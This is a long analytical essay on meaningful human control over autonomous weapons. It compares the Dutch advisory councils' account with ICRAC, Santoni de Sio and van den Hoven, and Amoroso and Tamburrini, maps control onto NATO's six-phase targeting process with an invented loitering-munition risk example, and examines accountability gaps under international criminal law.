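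The councils borrowed an example from Article 36 to show why a commander needs to know more than that a weapon "attacks vehicles of type X". The weapon in the example recognises military vehicles by their shape and heat, but a school bus in a populated area may have a similar shape and give off similar heat. The commander therefore needs to know which features the weapon responds to and what else nearby has them. Article 36 added that the risk to civilians grows with the length of the search, the size of the area, the breadth of the target description and the number of people and objects that might fit it.

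Horowitz and Scharre hold that a person must have enough information to make an informed decision about whether his own action is lawful. No one in the chain needs to know everything. A pilot, for example, may rely on colleagues who have checked a planned target, provided he does not trust them blindly. This standard is sensible, but it leaves much of the difficulty to the law, because lawyers who disagree about what a reasonable commander should have known will also disagree about whether he had control.

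The third component concerns the system's designers. They have to decide which functions the machine will perform and which will be left to people, and therefore who is responsible for what. They must also make the system present relevant, well-organized information promptly whenever somebody has to make a decision. The councils cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that people also need time to think, and the engineer Jason Millar, who referred to research in which background noise or a dirty workplace made people's ethical decisions less consistent. If that research is right, the layout of a control room affects the quality of control.

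Designers should also fit the weapon with a data recorder. Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had complained that existing unmanned weapons stored no data that could be used to investigate an unlawful attack. Manufacturers and buyers must then test the weapon under varied conditions to identify its risks. The armed forces have to teach commanders and operators how the weapon works, when they may lawfully use it, and ethics.

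Horowitz and Scharre say that design, testing and training should ensure "effective control over the use of the weapon". The councils changed this to ensuring that people deploy the weapon judiciously. The change may matter because it moves the emphasis from controlling the weapon to making a good decision about deploying it, which fits the councils' view that much of the control comes before launch.

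### ICRAC's standard and the catapult

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had proposed a much more demanding standard in May 2014, with three conditions that Horowitz and Scharre reproduce. A commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to perceive and react to any change since planning the attack. He must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm may follow. He must also have a means to quickly suspend or abort the attack.

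The councils quoted ICRAC's first and third conditions and replied that people have fought without meeting either since the invention of the catapult. They took this argument from Horowitz and Scharre, who date such fighting back to the first human who threw a rock in anger. Horowitz and Scharre also argued that states will not adopt a definition that rules out weapons they use without controversy. If control in ICRAC's sense has hardly ever existed in war, its absence does not distinguish autonomous weapons from earlier ones.

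This argument seems decisive against the demand for *full* awareness. No commander has ever had full awareness, and a definition of control is a poor one if it implies that archers never controlled their bows. But the councils also used the argument against the demand for an abort mechanism, where it is much weaker.

One problem is the time between launch and impact. A catapult's stone lands within seconds, so what the crew knew when they released it is still roughly true when it hits. A weapon like Harpy may search for a long time, and civilians can arrive in the meantime. People accepted a few seconds of ignorance about a target they had chosen, but that is poor evidence that they should accept much longer ignorance about an unknown one.

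An argument from what people have long accepted should also take long-standing restrictions into account. UNIDIR points out that states have limited how long some weapons may stay active. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A later CCW protocol limited the active life of anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from a distance. Both kinds of mine resemble Harpy more than a catapult does, because they keep acting after people have left them.

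Control also depends on whether people can intervene. A catapult crew could not be blamed for failing to recall a stone, but once engineers can build a weapon that people can redirect or abort, it is reasonable to ask why an armed force chose one that they can't. The British Brimstone missile is a small example. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an earlier version, which worked only in an autonomous mode, did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore asked for a modification that let a person select the target by laser. Rules for one campaign do not settle what is acceptable everywhere, but in this case an air force asked for more control over a weapon it already had.

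The catapult argument therefore shows that ICRAC's standard does not work as a definition for all weapons. It does not settle whether weapons that search for their own targets should meet a stricter standard.

The councils' objection about catapults does not address ICRAC's middle condition, which concerns time to think and which the councils did not quote. A catapult crew had plenty of time to think, so a better objection would have been that a Goalkeeper crew does not. Yet the councils cited Asaro's similar demand with apparent approval when they discussed design. They may have thought that a commander can do the necessary thinking before switching the system on, but they did not explain how to reconcile the two passages.

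### Why control, and not judgment or predictability

The councils considered two rivals to meaningful human control, both taken from the UNIDIR paper. American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Others would ask whether a weapon is predictable. The councils considered both to be parts of meaningful human control, and each too narrow to replace it.

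*Judgment* is needed because someone must decide whether he can leave the selection and attack of targets to a machine in a given situation. The councils held that control always includes judgment, but that a person can exercise judgment without having control. They gave no example, but a commander might weigh everything he knows about an erratic weapon, decide that the war is going badly enough to risk using it, and launch it. He would have exercised judgment, perhaps carefully, but he would not control what happens after the launch.

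The councils also said that judgment implies supervision rather than control. This is hard to follow, because supervising a weapon, as a Goalkeeper operator does, normally gives a person more control than deciding to launch one that he can't recall. The councils may have meant only that judgment is "more passive" than control, as UNIDIR had put it.

*Predictability* depends on both the weapon and its surroundings. The people who deploy a weapon must be able to foresee what might happen, though not exactly what will. A commander can do this more easily on the open sea than in a town full of civilians. UNIDIR distinguishes predicting what a weapon will do from predicting the result. A landmine's behaviour is highly predictable, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it.

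Predictability is also not enough for control. An operator who only presses a button when it lights up would lack meaningful control even if the weapon behaved in exactly the same way every time.

For a weapon that nobody can stop, control seems to add little once the commander has judged well and the weapon is predictable. The councils themselves describe the decision to deploy as giving up further direct control over the critical functions. After that, the commander has control only in the sense that the weapon does what he had good reason to expect. The councils' account therefore depends heavily on predictability, even though they rank it below control.

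### When control ends

According to the councils, people have meaningful human control only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave in a particular situation and explain its behaviour afterwards from their knowledge of how it works. The councils doubted that a commander could make a judicious decision to deploy the weapon at all if people could no longer do this.

They had in mind mainly weapons that learn from experience and rewrite their own rules, but they also mentioned that armed forces might hand command functions to computers, which could then activate weapons by accident.

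Requiring an explanation after the harm is done serves accountability, which is also why the councils wanted a recorder. Explanation also helps with prediction. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very accurately. It was relying on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. Anyone who had tested it on similar pictures would have predicted its answers correctly until it was shown a husky in snow. A person who can explain why a system behaves as it does has some basis for predicting what it will do in a new place, and a commander often needs to use a weapon in a new place.

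No weapon is perfectly predictable, and the councils accepted this when they asked only that people foresee what *might* happen. They did not say how often a weapon may surprise its users before they no longer have meaningful control, or how detailed an explanation of its behaviour must be. An investigator may accept the explanation that a weapon mistook a bus for a lorry because the two look alike in infrared, even if nobody can describe what each part of the software did.

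Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter on this point. They want the weapon to explain a proposed attack to its operator in terms he can understand and in time for him to use the explanation. In 2019 they judged that most deep neural networks could not do this, and concluded that weapons that fail this requirement are incompatible with meaningful human control.

### Tracking and tracing

Jeroen van den Hoven, the Delft ethicist whom the councils had consulted, published an account of meaningful human control with Filippo Santoni de Sio three years later. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone who acts under a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second.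 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both tests to people who act through machines.

Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The system would have to register children at the target if there were any, and not register any if there were none. If the facts gave people reason to change the plan, the system's behaviour would have to change accordingly.

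The tracking condition is stricter than the councils' account. After a commander launches a weapon like Harpy, a bus full of refugees might park beside the radar it finds. The commander would hold fire if he knew, but the weapon responds only to the radar, so it would attack. In this respect it does not track his reasons. The councils would ask whether he had good grounds before launch to expect no civilians there, whereas the tracking condition concerns what the weapon would do if he were wrong.

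In practice the two tests may be closer than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to satisfy the condition by arranging the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane so that they never meet a cyclist. A commander who uses a weapon only over empty sea does something similar. But the two philosophers thought that weapons of their day would not be under meaningful human control if they attacked without supervision in an unstructured environment.

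The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the weapon's limits well but regard its use as the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, nobody is in control, because no single person meets both requirements.

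The councils would probably object to this case too, because a commander who overestimates his weapon lacks the information they require. The accounts differ in how much they assume. Mark Roorda, whose work on targeting the councils cited, argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they deny that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. A general would have to assess, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether his staff could switch it off in time. Requiring him to understand all this does not ensure that he does, or that he feels responsible for what a computer has done.

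Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is looser in another way. The person who satisfies the tracing condition may be a designer, and the reasons that the system tracks may be a legislator's, whereas the councils focus on the commander. Neither account equates control with good conduct. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why he is to blame. The councils similarly said that control is meant to make compliance possible, but that people decide whether to comply.

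### Different levels of control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote their report for ICRAC, begin with what control is for. It should act as a fail-safe against unlawful harm, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They then distinguish five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
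2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The first two levels are the default. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if–then" rules that depend on the weapon's task, surroundings and abilities. The third level may be enough if planners have already identified the target, or in a desert or on the high seas where there are no civilians. The fourth is acceptable only for defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets. The fifth is incompatible with meaningful human control, unless people have confined the weapon so tightly in space and time that every choice of target is really theirs.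 A salvo of missiles fired at one line of tanks would meet this condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach overly permissive, and their own rules are stricter in almost every case. Goalkeeper is acceptable under both approaches, but Harpy is not, because it belongs on the fifth level and its long search for a target also counts against it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to approve each attack on a crewed ship, even over the open sea.

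ICRAC's 2019 report insists that a person approve or supervise nearly every attack, but it rejects a uniform strict standard for every weapon, partly because such a standard might ban weapons whose lawfulness nobody has disputed. For this point it cites the same pages of Horowitz and Scharre from which the councils took their catapult example. The report thus accepts the sound part of the objection to ICRAC's 2014 standard.

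## Human control across the six phases of targeting

Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels mostly concern what people do shortly before or during an attack. AIV and CAVV wanted the states in the CCW talks to consider the wider loop instead, of which the weapon's own search and attack are only a short part.

According to the councils, people who use force normally expect to control who or what they attack, when, where, why and how. A sentry who shoots at an intruder decides all five at once. The staff of an air campaign decide them over days or weeks, starting with why. If they use an autonomous weapon, they choose the type of target and the limits of the search, but not the individual target, and therefore not exactly when and where the weapon will hit it. Nobody reviews the attack once the weapon has found its target, so people make the decisive choice to use force earlier, when they decide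 to deploy and activate the weapon.

A commander deploys the weapon, but other people write the rules of engagement, program the target categories or activate it. The councils therefore thought that several people can usually be held accountable for one attack.

The councils used a targeting process that NATO already uses for every kind of weapon and for non-violent measures. AIV/CAVV kept the English names of the phases even in the Dutch text. They took their outline of the six phases from Mark Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), in which Roorda thanked Terry Gill and Merel Ekelhof for their comments. Gill and Ekelhof both took part in the councils' work. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes the process in more detail.

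The three accounts agree closely, but because they come from a small circle, their agreement is not strong evidence that armed forces work this way. Ekelhof's fieldwork is better evidence because she attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners. She reports several ways practice departs from the scheme.

### The phases and an invented example

Suppose a NATO force wants to fly aircraft along an enemy coast. The enemy has mobile air-defence radars there, all of one type. The force has a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Like Harpy, the munition responds to signals from that type of radar, and nobody can call it back.

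Before phase 1, the North Atlantic Council, in which NATO's member states are represented, sets the political goals and approves *target sets*, broad categories such as ground forces, electric power or air defences. A commander must ask the council before attacking anything outside these sets. Here the council approves air defences.

**Phase 1: end state and commander's objectives.** The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the political goals into military ones, and his staff turn those into tasks. In the example, the task is to keep the coastal radars, for five days, from guiding missiles at NATO aircraft. In this phase humanitarian law serves mainly as a guideline. The objectives must also respect the operation's mandate and the law on when states may use force.

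This gives everyone later in the process a way to tell whether an attack still serves a purpose. If the flights end early, for example, there is no reason to launch another munition. Ekelhof quotes American air force doctrine, which uses the phrase "blind target servicing" for what happens when staff get lost in daily detail and forget the objectives.

**Phase 2: target development and prioritisation.** Intelligence staff and targeteers, specialists in studying possible targets, narrow the target sets down to things the force may attack. The principle of distinction matters most in this phase. A target must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. The staff also list what the force must not attack, such as hospitals, embassies and cultural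 property. Legal and political advisers discuss the proposed targets with the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

In the example, the staff have located three of the radars and know there are others somewhere along the coast. They learn that some civilian radars in the region have a similar signal, and they put those they can find on the no-strike list. The list affects the munition only once somebody uses it to exclude an area or change the signal criteria.

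**Phase 3: capabilities analysis.** The staff work out which means suits each target, with distinction and precaution as the main rules. They must rule out any weapon that would cause excessive harm to civilians, and if several would work, they must take care to choose one that keeps that harm low. A guided missile is the obvious choice for the three radars they have located. For the others, they could jam the signals, send crewed aircraft to search, or use the loitering munition. They can still decide at this point that an autonomous weapon is unsuitable.

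**Phase 4: commander's decision and force assignment.** The joint force commander matches weapons to targets and assigns the mission to a unit. Proportionality and precaution now matter most, and the staff prepare detailed estimates of the harm to civilians. The commander can attach conditions to the mission, and Roorda writes that their strictness depends on how much the commander trusts the unit to obey the law. In the example, the commander restricts the munition to a 20-by-20-kilometre square of sea and coast for at most four hours.

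His estimate is much harder to make than usual. The staff can study the buildings around one radar for a guided missile, but for the munition they have to consider every place in the square where a radar might be.

In **phase 5, mission planning and force execution**, the unit repeats the earlier steps in finer detail, considering the latest intelligence, the time of day, the habits of nearby civilians and the direction of the attack. Proportionality and precaution remain the main rules, and the plan should allow for unexpected events as far as possible. The unit's commander approves the mission, and a soldier activates the weapon.

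With most weapons, people still have a lot to do at this stage. Ekelhof describes mission execution as its own cycle of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. After launch, people carry out none of the first five steps.

The councils' second annexe is a table of the six phases and the law that applies to them. It lists activation last under phase 5, and according to a footnote, an autonomous weapon then selects and engages its targets independently. The ministers placed activation at the same point in written answers that the Tweede Kamer published in 2016, with people using the weapon at the end of phase 5 and assessing its effects in phase 6. The weapon may therefore search for up to four hours between the two phases, while people have no task that could change the outcome. In 2016, the main dispute became whether people need such a task.

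**Phase 6: assessment.** Staff at every level examine what the attack achieved, whether it harmed civilians and whether everyone complied with humanitarian law. Their findings inform the next round of planning. The councils thought control is stronger when a command centre receives such feedback on how autonomous weapons perform. The feedback can't help anyone the munition has already hit, but it may prevent another mistake.

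That depends on somebody noticing the first one. Ekelhof points out that harm to civilians may not be apparent after an air attack unless people investigate on the ground. If the munition destroyed itself along with a harbour radar at night, the staff might see only that a signal had stopped and record a success.

The councils warned in the annexe that the six-phase model is simplified. The real process is iterative and often has no clearly separate steps. For example, new intelligence in phase 5 may send the staff back to phase 2. Many legal rules also matter in several or all phases. Distinction matters most in phase 2, but a unit that discovers in phase 5 that its target is a weather station still must not attack it. Accounts also differ on the order of the steps. Ekelhof puts the estimate of civilian harm in phase 3, while the councils put the detailed version in phase 4.

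### The point of no return

Roorda thinks special attention should go to the last decision in this series through which people can still influence the direct violent effects. Its timing depends on the weapon. A sniper makes it when he pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that people can redirect in flight, it comes some time after launch, when redirecting it is no longer feasible. For a platform that searches an area for tanks and fires at those it recognises, it comes at launch, even though the platform may not fire for hours.

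Whoever makes this decision must know the weapon and the situation, and must also consider what could change between the decision and the weapon's effect. This hardly matters for a sniper, because the bullet arrives almost at once, but for the loitering munition it may be the hardest requirement to meet.

Roorda concludes that a weapon only has to be good enough for the situation in which people use it. If the commander is not convinced that the effects will be lawful, he should postpone the attack, plan further or cancel it. This rule is sensible, though it depends heavily on one person's forecast. It explains why the councils could accept weapons that cannot apply the law themselves.

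### What makes control stronger or weaker

The councils treated control as a matter of degree, and wrote that it is "more pronounced" when a weapon's effects are predictable. Predictability depends partly on the factors Article 36 had named: the length and area of the search, the breadth of the target criteria, and the people and objects that might fit them. The councils also named the weapon's task and mobility. A weapon that only shoots down incoming missiles deals with fewer kinds of situations than one that attacks targets on land. A gun on a ship can only hit what comes within its range, while a drone can travel to places its users know less well.

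People set most of these factors in a particular phase. Targeteers define the target in phase 2, and someone programs the criteria to match. The choice of weapon in phase 3 largely determines the weapon's mobility. The commander limits the area and duration in phase 4, and the unit can tighten those limits in phase 5. The staff can't control how many civilians live on the coast, but it can choose the place and time of the attack, and sometimes warn people or close off an area.

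The best argument for looking at the wider loop seems to be that much of what makes an autonomous weapon dangerous or safe depends on decisions people make before launch. Someone who only watched the weapon select its target would miss those decisions.

The factors have to be judged together, though. Four hours over an empty ocean may be safer than ten minutes over a port, so a limit on duration alone would be a poor guide to the risk.

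### How large is the risk?

Some simple arithmetic shows how the factors combine. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that civilian radars similar enough to confuse the munition occur at a density of 0.001 per square kilometre, or one in every 1,000. The commander's square covers 400 square kilometres, so on average it contains 0.4 of them. Suppose also that the munition has a 5% chance of attacking each one. The expected number of wrongful attacks is then

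0.001 × 400 × 0.05 = 0.02.

If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. A force that carried out fifty such missions should expect about one wrongful attack.

Now suppose the sides of the square are 40 kilometres long instead of 20, which quadruples the area, and that the square includes a busier stretch of coast with twice the density of look-alikes. With the same munition and software, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises eightfold to 0.16, and the chance of at least one rises to about 15%.

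| Plan | Look-alikes the munition may meet | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original square, 20 km on each side | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Smaller square, 10 km on each side | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Original square, stricter criteria (1% chance of attacking each) | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Original square, with look-alikes coming and going for four hours | 1.2 | 0.06 | 6% |
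| Square 40 km on each side, twice the density | 3.2 | 0.16 | 15% |

The fourth row shows why duration matters. Some look-alikes may be on ships, or may switch on and off, but the basic sum treats them as fixed. If new ones replace half of them every hour, 0.2 new ones appear in the square each hour, and in four hours the munition may meet three times as many as there were at the start.

The commander can therefore reduce the risk by shrinking the area, shortening the search or requiring a closer match to the signal. He can also ask for better intelligence on civilian radars, or choose a weapon that lets a person confirm each target.

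Most of these changes have drawbacks. A smaller search area makes the munition less likely to find the military radar, and stricter criteria make it more likely to fail to attack one it finds. If the staff could shrink the square to a few hundred metres, they would know roughly where the radar was and could use an ordinary guided missile. A munition like this is most useful when its users don't know where the targets are, but that is also when it is hardest for them to keep the risk low.

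### What the sum leaves out

The result depends on the estimates used. The 5% may come from tests in a desert, and the density may be little better than a guess. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the true density is ten times as high, the overall chance of a wrongful attack is nearly 4% instead of 2%. Mistakes also may not be independent. If the software confuses one make of harbour radar with the military type, it may do so every time, and a force that launches many munitions could hit several harbours before anyone notices.

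The sum may be too pessimistic in one respect, because the munition can attack only once. If it finds a military radar first, it can no longer hit a civilian one.

The sum also counts only attacks on the wrong object. A correct attack on a military radar parked beside a block of flats could kill more people than a mistaken attack on an unstaffed radar mast in a harbour. Some mistaken attacks are also worse than others, since destroying an airport's radar could endanger aircraft about to land.

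The calculation does not determine whether a 2% chance of a wrongful attack is acceptable. The councils wrote that people may use autonomous weapons only where it is "almost certain" that the weapons will not violate humanitarian law. They gave no figure for "almost certain", and a mistaken attack is not automatically a violation. A commander has to decide whether a 98% chance of avoiding a wrongful attack is enough, and how much the military benefit of destroying the radar should affect that decision.

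More advanced software would not necessarily make the commander's decision easier. Roorda describes a paradox in which the more sophisticated a weapon is, the less a commander may understand how it will respond, and the more he may want to restrict it. He might then use a weapon designed for complicated missions mostly for simple ones.

### Where the six phases fit badly

Digital Watch reported in *The human-machine relationship* (2018) that Ekelhof presented the six phases at a CCW session in Geneva in April 2018 as NATO's process for *deliberate* targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff prepare a specific target in advance, such as one vehicle at a known place. Many targets turn up only during an operation, and NATO calls the process for attacking them *dynamic targeting*. For example, the commander may already have approved attacks on enemy vehicles of a certain type, but nobody has yet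 examined the particular vehicle a unit finds. Roorda explains that before the unit attacks it, staff must collect more data about it and get approval from someone with the authority to give it.

Some of these targets, such as mobile rocket launchers, are *time-sensitive*, meaning that they pose an immediate danger or offer a valuable opportunity that will soon pass. The staff still have to check them, but have much less time.

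The munition in the example searches for targets that would normally require dynamic targeting, because the commander has approved a type of radar but nobody has located the individual radars. If a crewed aircraft did the searching, a person could examine each radar before attacking it. Nobody examines the radars the munition finds, because people have finished their part before it finds any.

An autonomous weapon therefore doesn't go through quite the same process as other weapons. It skips a check that NATO otherwise requires for such targets, and the commander has to compensate with tighter limits. To reduce uncertainty, Roorda suggests, among other things, limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting, but that is hard to do with a weapon whose purpose is to find targets that nobody has located.

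Self-defence fits the scheme even less well. Ekelhof leaves it out of her analysis because people under attack have little time to plan and don't go through an elaborate targeting process. For this reason she sets aside systems such as Patriot and Phalanx, an American ship's gun that does much the same job as Goalkeeper. People do decide in advance when to switch such a system on and which threats it should respond to, but advisers don't discuss each incoming missile. The systems Dutch crews have most experience with are therefore poor examples of control through the six phases.

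The scheme also assumes that staff have time for phase 2. Working out how an enemy's air defences or oil industry functions and where it is vulnerable can take many months. NATO's formal process starts only after its members have decided to intervene, and preparing targets before there is a conflict is politically awkward. Ekelhof reports that NATO members learned in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State how easily they can run out of prepared targets, sometimes within days. When that happens, she says, forces mostly react to events.

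This is a practical problem for the councils' argument, which relies on careful preparation to keep autonomous weapons under control. A commander whose staff have run out of prepared targets has a particularly strong reason to launch a weapon that finds its own.

Ekelhof's broadest criticism is that the debate concentrates on weapons and gives too little attention to the software people use earlier in the process. Much of target selection takes place in phase 2, and by one estimate she cites, intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of all targeting. In 2018 the US Department of Defense was introducing software to label drone video through Project Maven, because analysts spent 80% of their time on chores such as watching, counting and typing.

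Such software does not fire anything, but if it labels a farmer as a combatant or leaves out footage of children in his house, it affects what the commander believes when he approves the target. The councils' wider loop is useful because it includes these earlier steps. It also means that people can lose control long before anyone launches a weapon, even if the weapon is not autonomous. For example, a pilot could fire an ordinary guided missile at a target that he and his commander had both approved but that a program had in effect chosen.

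## Existing law, weapon reviews and responsibility for attacks

The law of war places duties on the people who use a program that picks targets, not on the program itself, whether it runs on an intelligence officer's computer or inside a drone. AIV and CAVV based their 2015 legal argument on this point, so they could accept autonomous weapons while saying that machines are unable to apply the law.

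### The argument for legality

The argument starts from the claim that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as a class. A drone that attacks radars and a gun that shoots down missiles have little in common except that they perform their critical functions by themselves, and this alone meets none of the three grounds for banning a weapon. An autonomous weapon that spreads bacteria would be illegal because of the bacteria rather than the autonomy.

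AIV and CAVV also considered the Martens Clause, a provision from the Hague peace conferences. It leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. The councils found no customary rule against killing with computerised weapons, and none that requires enemies to meet face to face. They wrote that armies have killed from a distance since the ballista. This addresses the objection to distance, but many critics object instead that nobody decides to attack the particular person who dies.

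The councils also claimed that autonomous weapons cannot apply distinction, proportionality and precaution by themselves, or at least not in most situations over the ten years they considered. For example, a civilian becomes a lawful target while he takes a direct part in hostilities. Someone has to judge whether his act is harmful enough, whether it causes the harm, whether it is connected to one of the warring parties, and how long he remains a target. Existing weapons can recognise a type of radar, so they can tell military from civilian objects in narrow circumstances, but this does not enable them to weigh the radar's military value against the lives of people nearby.

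People must therefore apply the rules, and they must do so before launch because nobody can stop an autonomous weapon afterwards. For this reason, AIV and CAVV allowed deployment only where lawful results are "almost certain". They expected this to be generally possible on the high seas, under water, in the air and in thinly populated areas. If nobody can estimate the harm to civilians in advance, the commander may not use the weapon.

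The councils' conclusion requires more certainty than their premises support. A commander who fires an ordinary missile must not have serious doubts about the target or expect excessive harm to civilians, but the law does not require the commander to be almost certain that nothing will go wrong. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the councils asked only for "sufficient certainty". A higher standard makes sense because nobody can correct a mistake after launch, but the councils wrote as if existing law already required it.

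All of this concerns fighting in an armed conflict. In police work, human rights law allows lethal force only in narrowly defined situations, and officers can usually try to arrest a suspect instead. The councils thought using an autonomous weapon to kill someone outside hostilities would almost always be unlawful.

### Why control did not need a new rule

To apply the law before launch, a commander needs to know how the weapon behaves, what it may attack and who is nearby. AIV and CAVV required much the same knowledge for meaningful human control. They therefore saw such control as a standard that follows from existing law and from practices such as the targeting process, rather than as a new norm. They proposed an interpretative guide in which states could collect their best practices.

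The choice matters when a weapon produces lawful results without meaningful human control. Suppose a weapon rewrites its own rules and nobody can explain how it works, but it has attacked only warships in hundreds of trials at sea. Using it would be illegal if control were a separate norm, but if control is only a means of complying with other rules, the weapon's record might give a commander enough reason to expect lawful results. The councils would still have rejected the weapon, because they held that nobody should use a weapon without meaningful human control. However, they took that position in their chapter on ethics, and their legal argument alone does not quite establish it.

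In 2016, the Socialist Party suggested that states had banned mines and biological and chemical weapons partly because people lacked control over them, which would be a precedent for a separate norm. In written answers that the Tweede Kamer published, the ministers denied this and said states had banned these weapons for their effects, such as unnecessary suffering or the inability to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. The two explanations are hard to separate for mines, which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians because nobody is there to do so when someone steps on one.

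### A gap or a shift?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the main legal argument against the councils' position, that fully autonomous weapons could kill unlawfully without anyone being held accountable. Convicting the machine would serve no useful purpose because it has no intentions and could not perceive punishment. The operator and the programmer usually would not have intended the unlawful attack and might not have foreseen it. Victims who sue for damages would face high costs and, in the United States, the immunity of the armed forces and their contractors. Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban these weapons.

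AIV and CAVV replied that accountability remains but moves from the soldier who picks a target to the commander who deploys the weapon and the soldier who activates it, because the decision to attack is implicit in their actions. They cannot use the weapon's complexity or the hours between launch and attack as an excuse, and both are reasons to be more careful before launch.

Human Rights Watch and the councils were partly discussing different weapons. Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons as weapons without meaningful human control and said that none existed yet. The councils denied that there was an accountability gap as long as people decide on deployment, but accepted that one could emerge if people no longer did. Both positions could be right, but some of the arguments in *Mind the Gap* also apply to a weapon like Harpy. For example, a commander may not understand the technology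 well enough to anticipate a particular mistake, or may be unable to prevent it.

In their reply, the councils also move rather quickly from causal to criminal responsibility. They wrote that accountability can always be traced back to a human action, the decision to deploy. That is true, but a criminal court also has to establish what the person who made that decision intended or knew.

### Deliberate misuse and recklessness

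Responsibility is easiest to assign when misuse is deliberate. Leaders who use an autonomous weapon to kill civilians are as guilty as if they had used artillery, and the weapon's programming may help to prove their intent. Human Rights Watch accepts this but expects such cases to be rare.

Recklessness is a harder case. Under Dutch law, as AIV and CAVV describe it, a commander is liable for a war crime if he knowingly accepts a substantial risk that his actions will result in one. He might do so by using a weapon in a kind of situation it was not designed for, or by leaving it to badly trained operators. The councils compared the second case to a 2004 ruling of the Ethiopia-Eritrea Claims Commission, which held Eritrea responsible for an air raid at Mekele partly because Eritrea had used "utterly inexperienced" pilots. The comparison is useful, but the commission was judging a state and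 did not have to decide whether any officer was guilty of a crime.

The International Criminal Court applies a stricter test. Under article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a person is normally guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, this means that he wanted to cause it or was aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the invented example, the commander sends a loitering munition over a busy coast and accepts a 15% chance that it will attack a civilian radar. He knows only that this may happen.

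Most scholars read article 30 of the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness, and the International Criminal Court's case law has tended to support this reading. AIV and CAVV acknowledged that if it is correct, "there would be an accountability gap". They argued that judges or states could still accept recklessness as sufficient, since the case law is not settled. They also said that every national legal system has some version of recklessness, so national courts can convict where the international court cannot.

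The second answer helps in a country that prosecutes its own soldiers. But the gap would remain where national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute, and the International Criminal Court exists largely for those cases. The councils are also more confident in their conclusions than in the chapter behind them. They conclude that there is no accountability gap as long as people decide on deployment, and do not mention article 30.

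### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be liable for crimes they did not order. A commander is liable if his subordinates committed a crime, he knew or should have known about it, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it punished. Some lawyers hoped this doctrine would cover autonomous weapons, with the weapon treated as the subordinate.

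Both sides reject treating an autonomous weapon as a commander's subordinate. A commander has a duty to punish soldiers who commit crimes, but it makes no sense to blame him for failing to punish a drone. Human Rights Watch adds that command responsibility requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do because it has no state of mind. AIV and CAVV cited the organisation's report on this point and agreed that the weapon is not a subordinate.

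They disagree about how much this matters. The councils had other grounds for holding the commander responsible, above all his own reckless decision to deploy the weapon. The doctrine also still applies between a commander and his soldiers, so he is liable if he should have known that one of them was using an autonomous weapon to commit crimes. The councils saw a problem when the soldier understands the weapon much better than his commander. They wanted weapon reviews to ensure that commanders can carry out their responsibilities.

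The councils returned to these questions in 2021, in a chapter based on a paper they had commissioned from a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubts that the person who fires the weapon can bear much of the responsibility. Operators often have so little control over a fast, complex system that a court could hardly find the required intent. Commanders are easier to hold responsible, because they can ask for technical information before they decide. This weakens the part of the 2015 account that made the soldier who activates the weapon accountable alongside the commander.

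Boutin also describes a proposal to treat operators as guilty if they foresee and accept the risk of an attack on civilians. AIV and CAVV thought international criminal law arguably already allows this. They also raised the possibility of punishing negligence, which Dutch law punishes in cases such as culpable homicide but international criminal law does not.

### Failures that nobody could foresee

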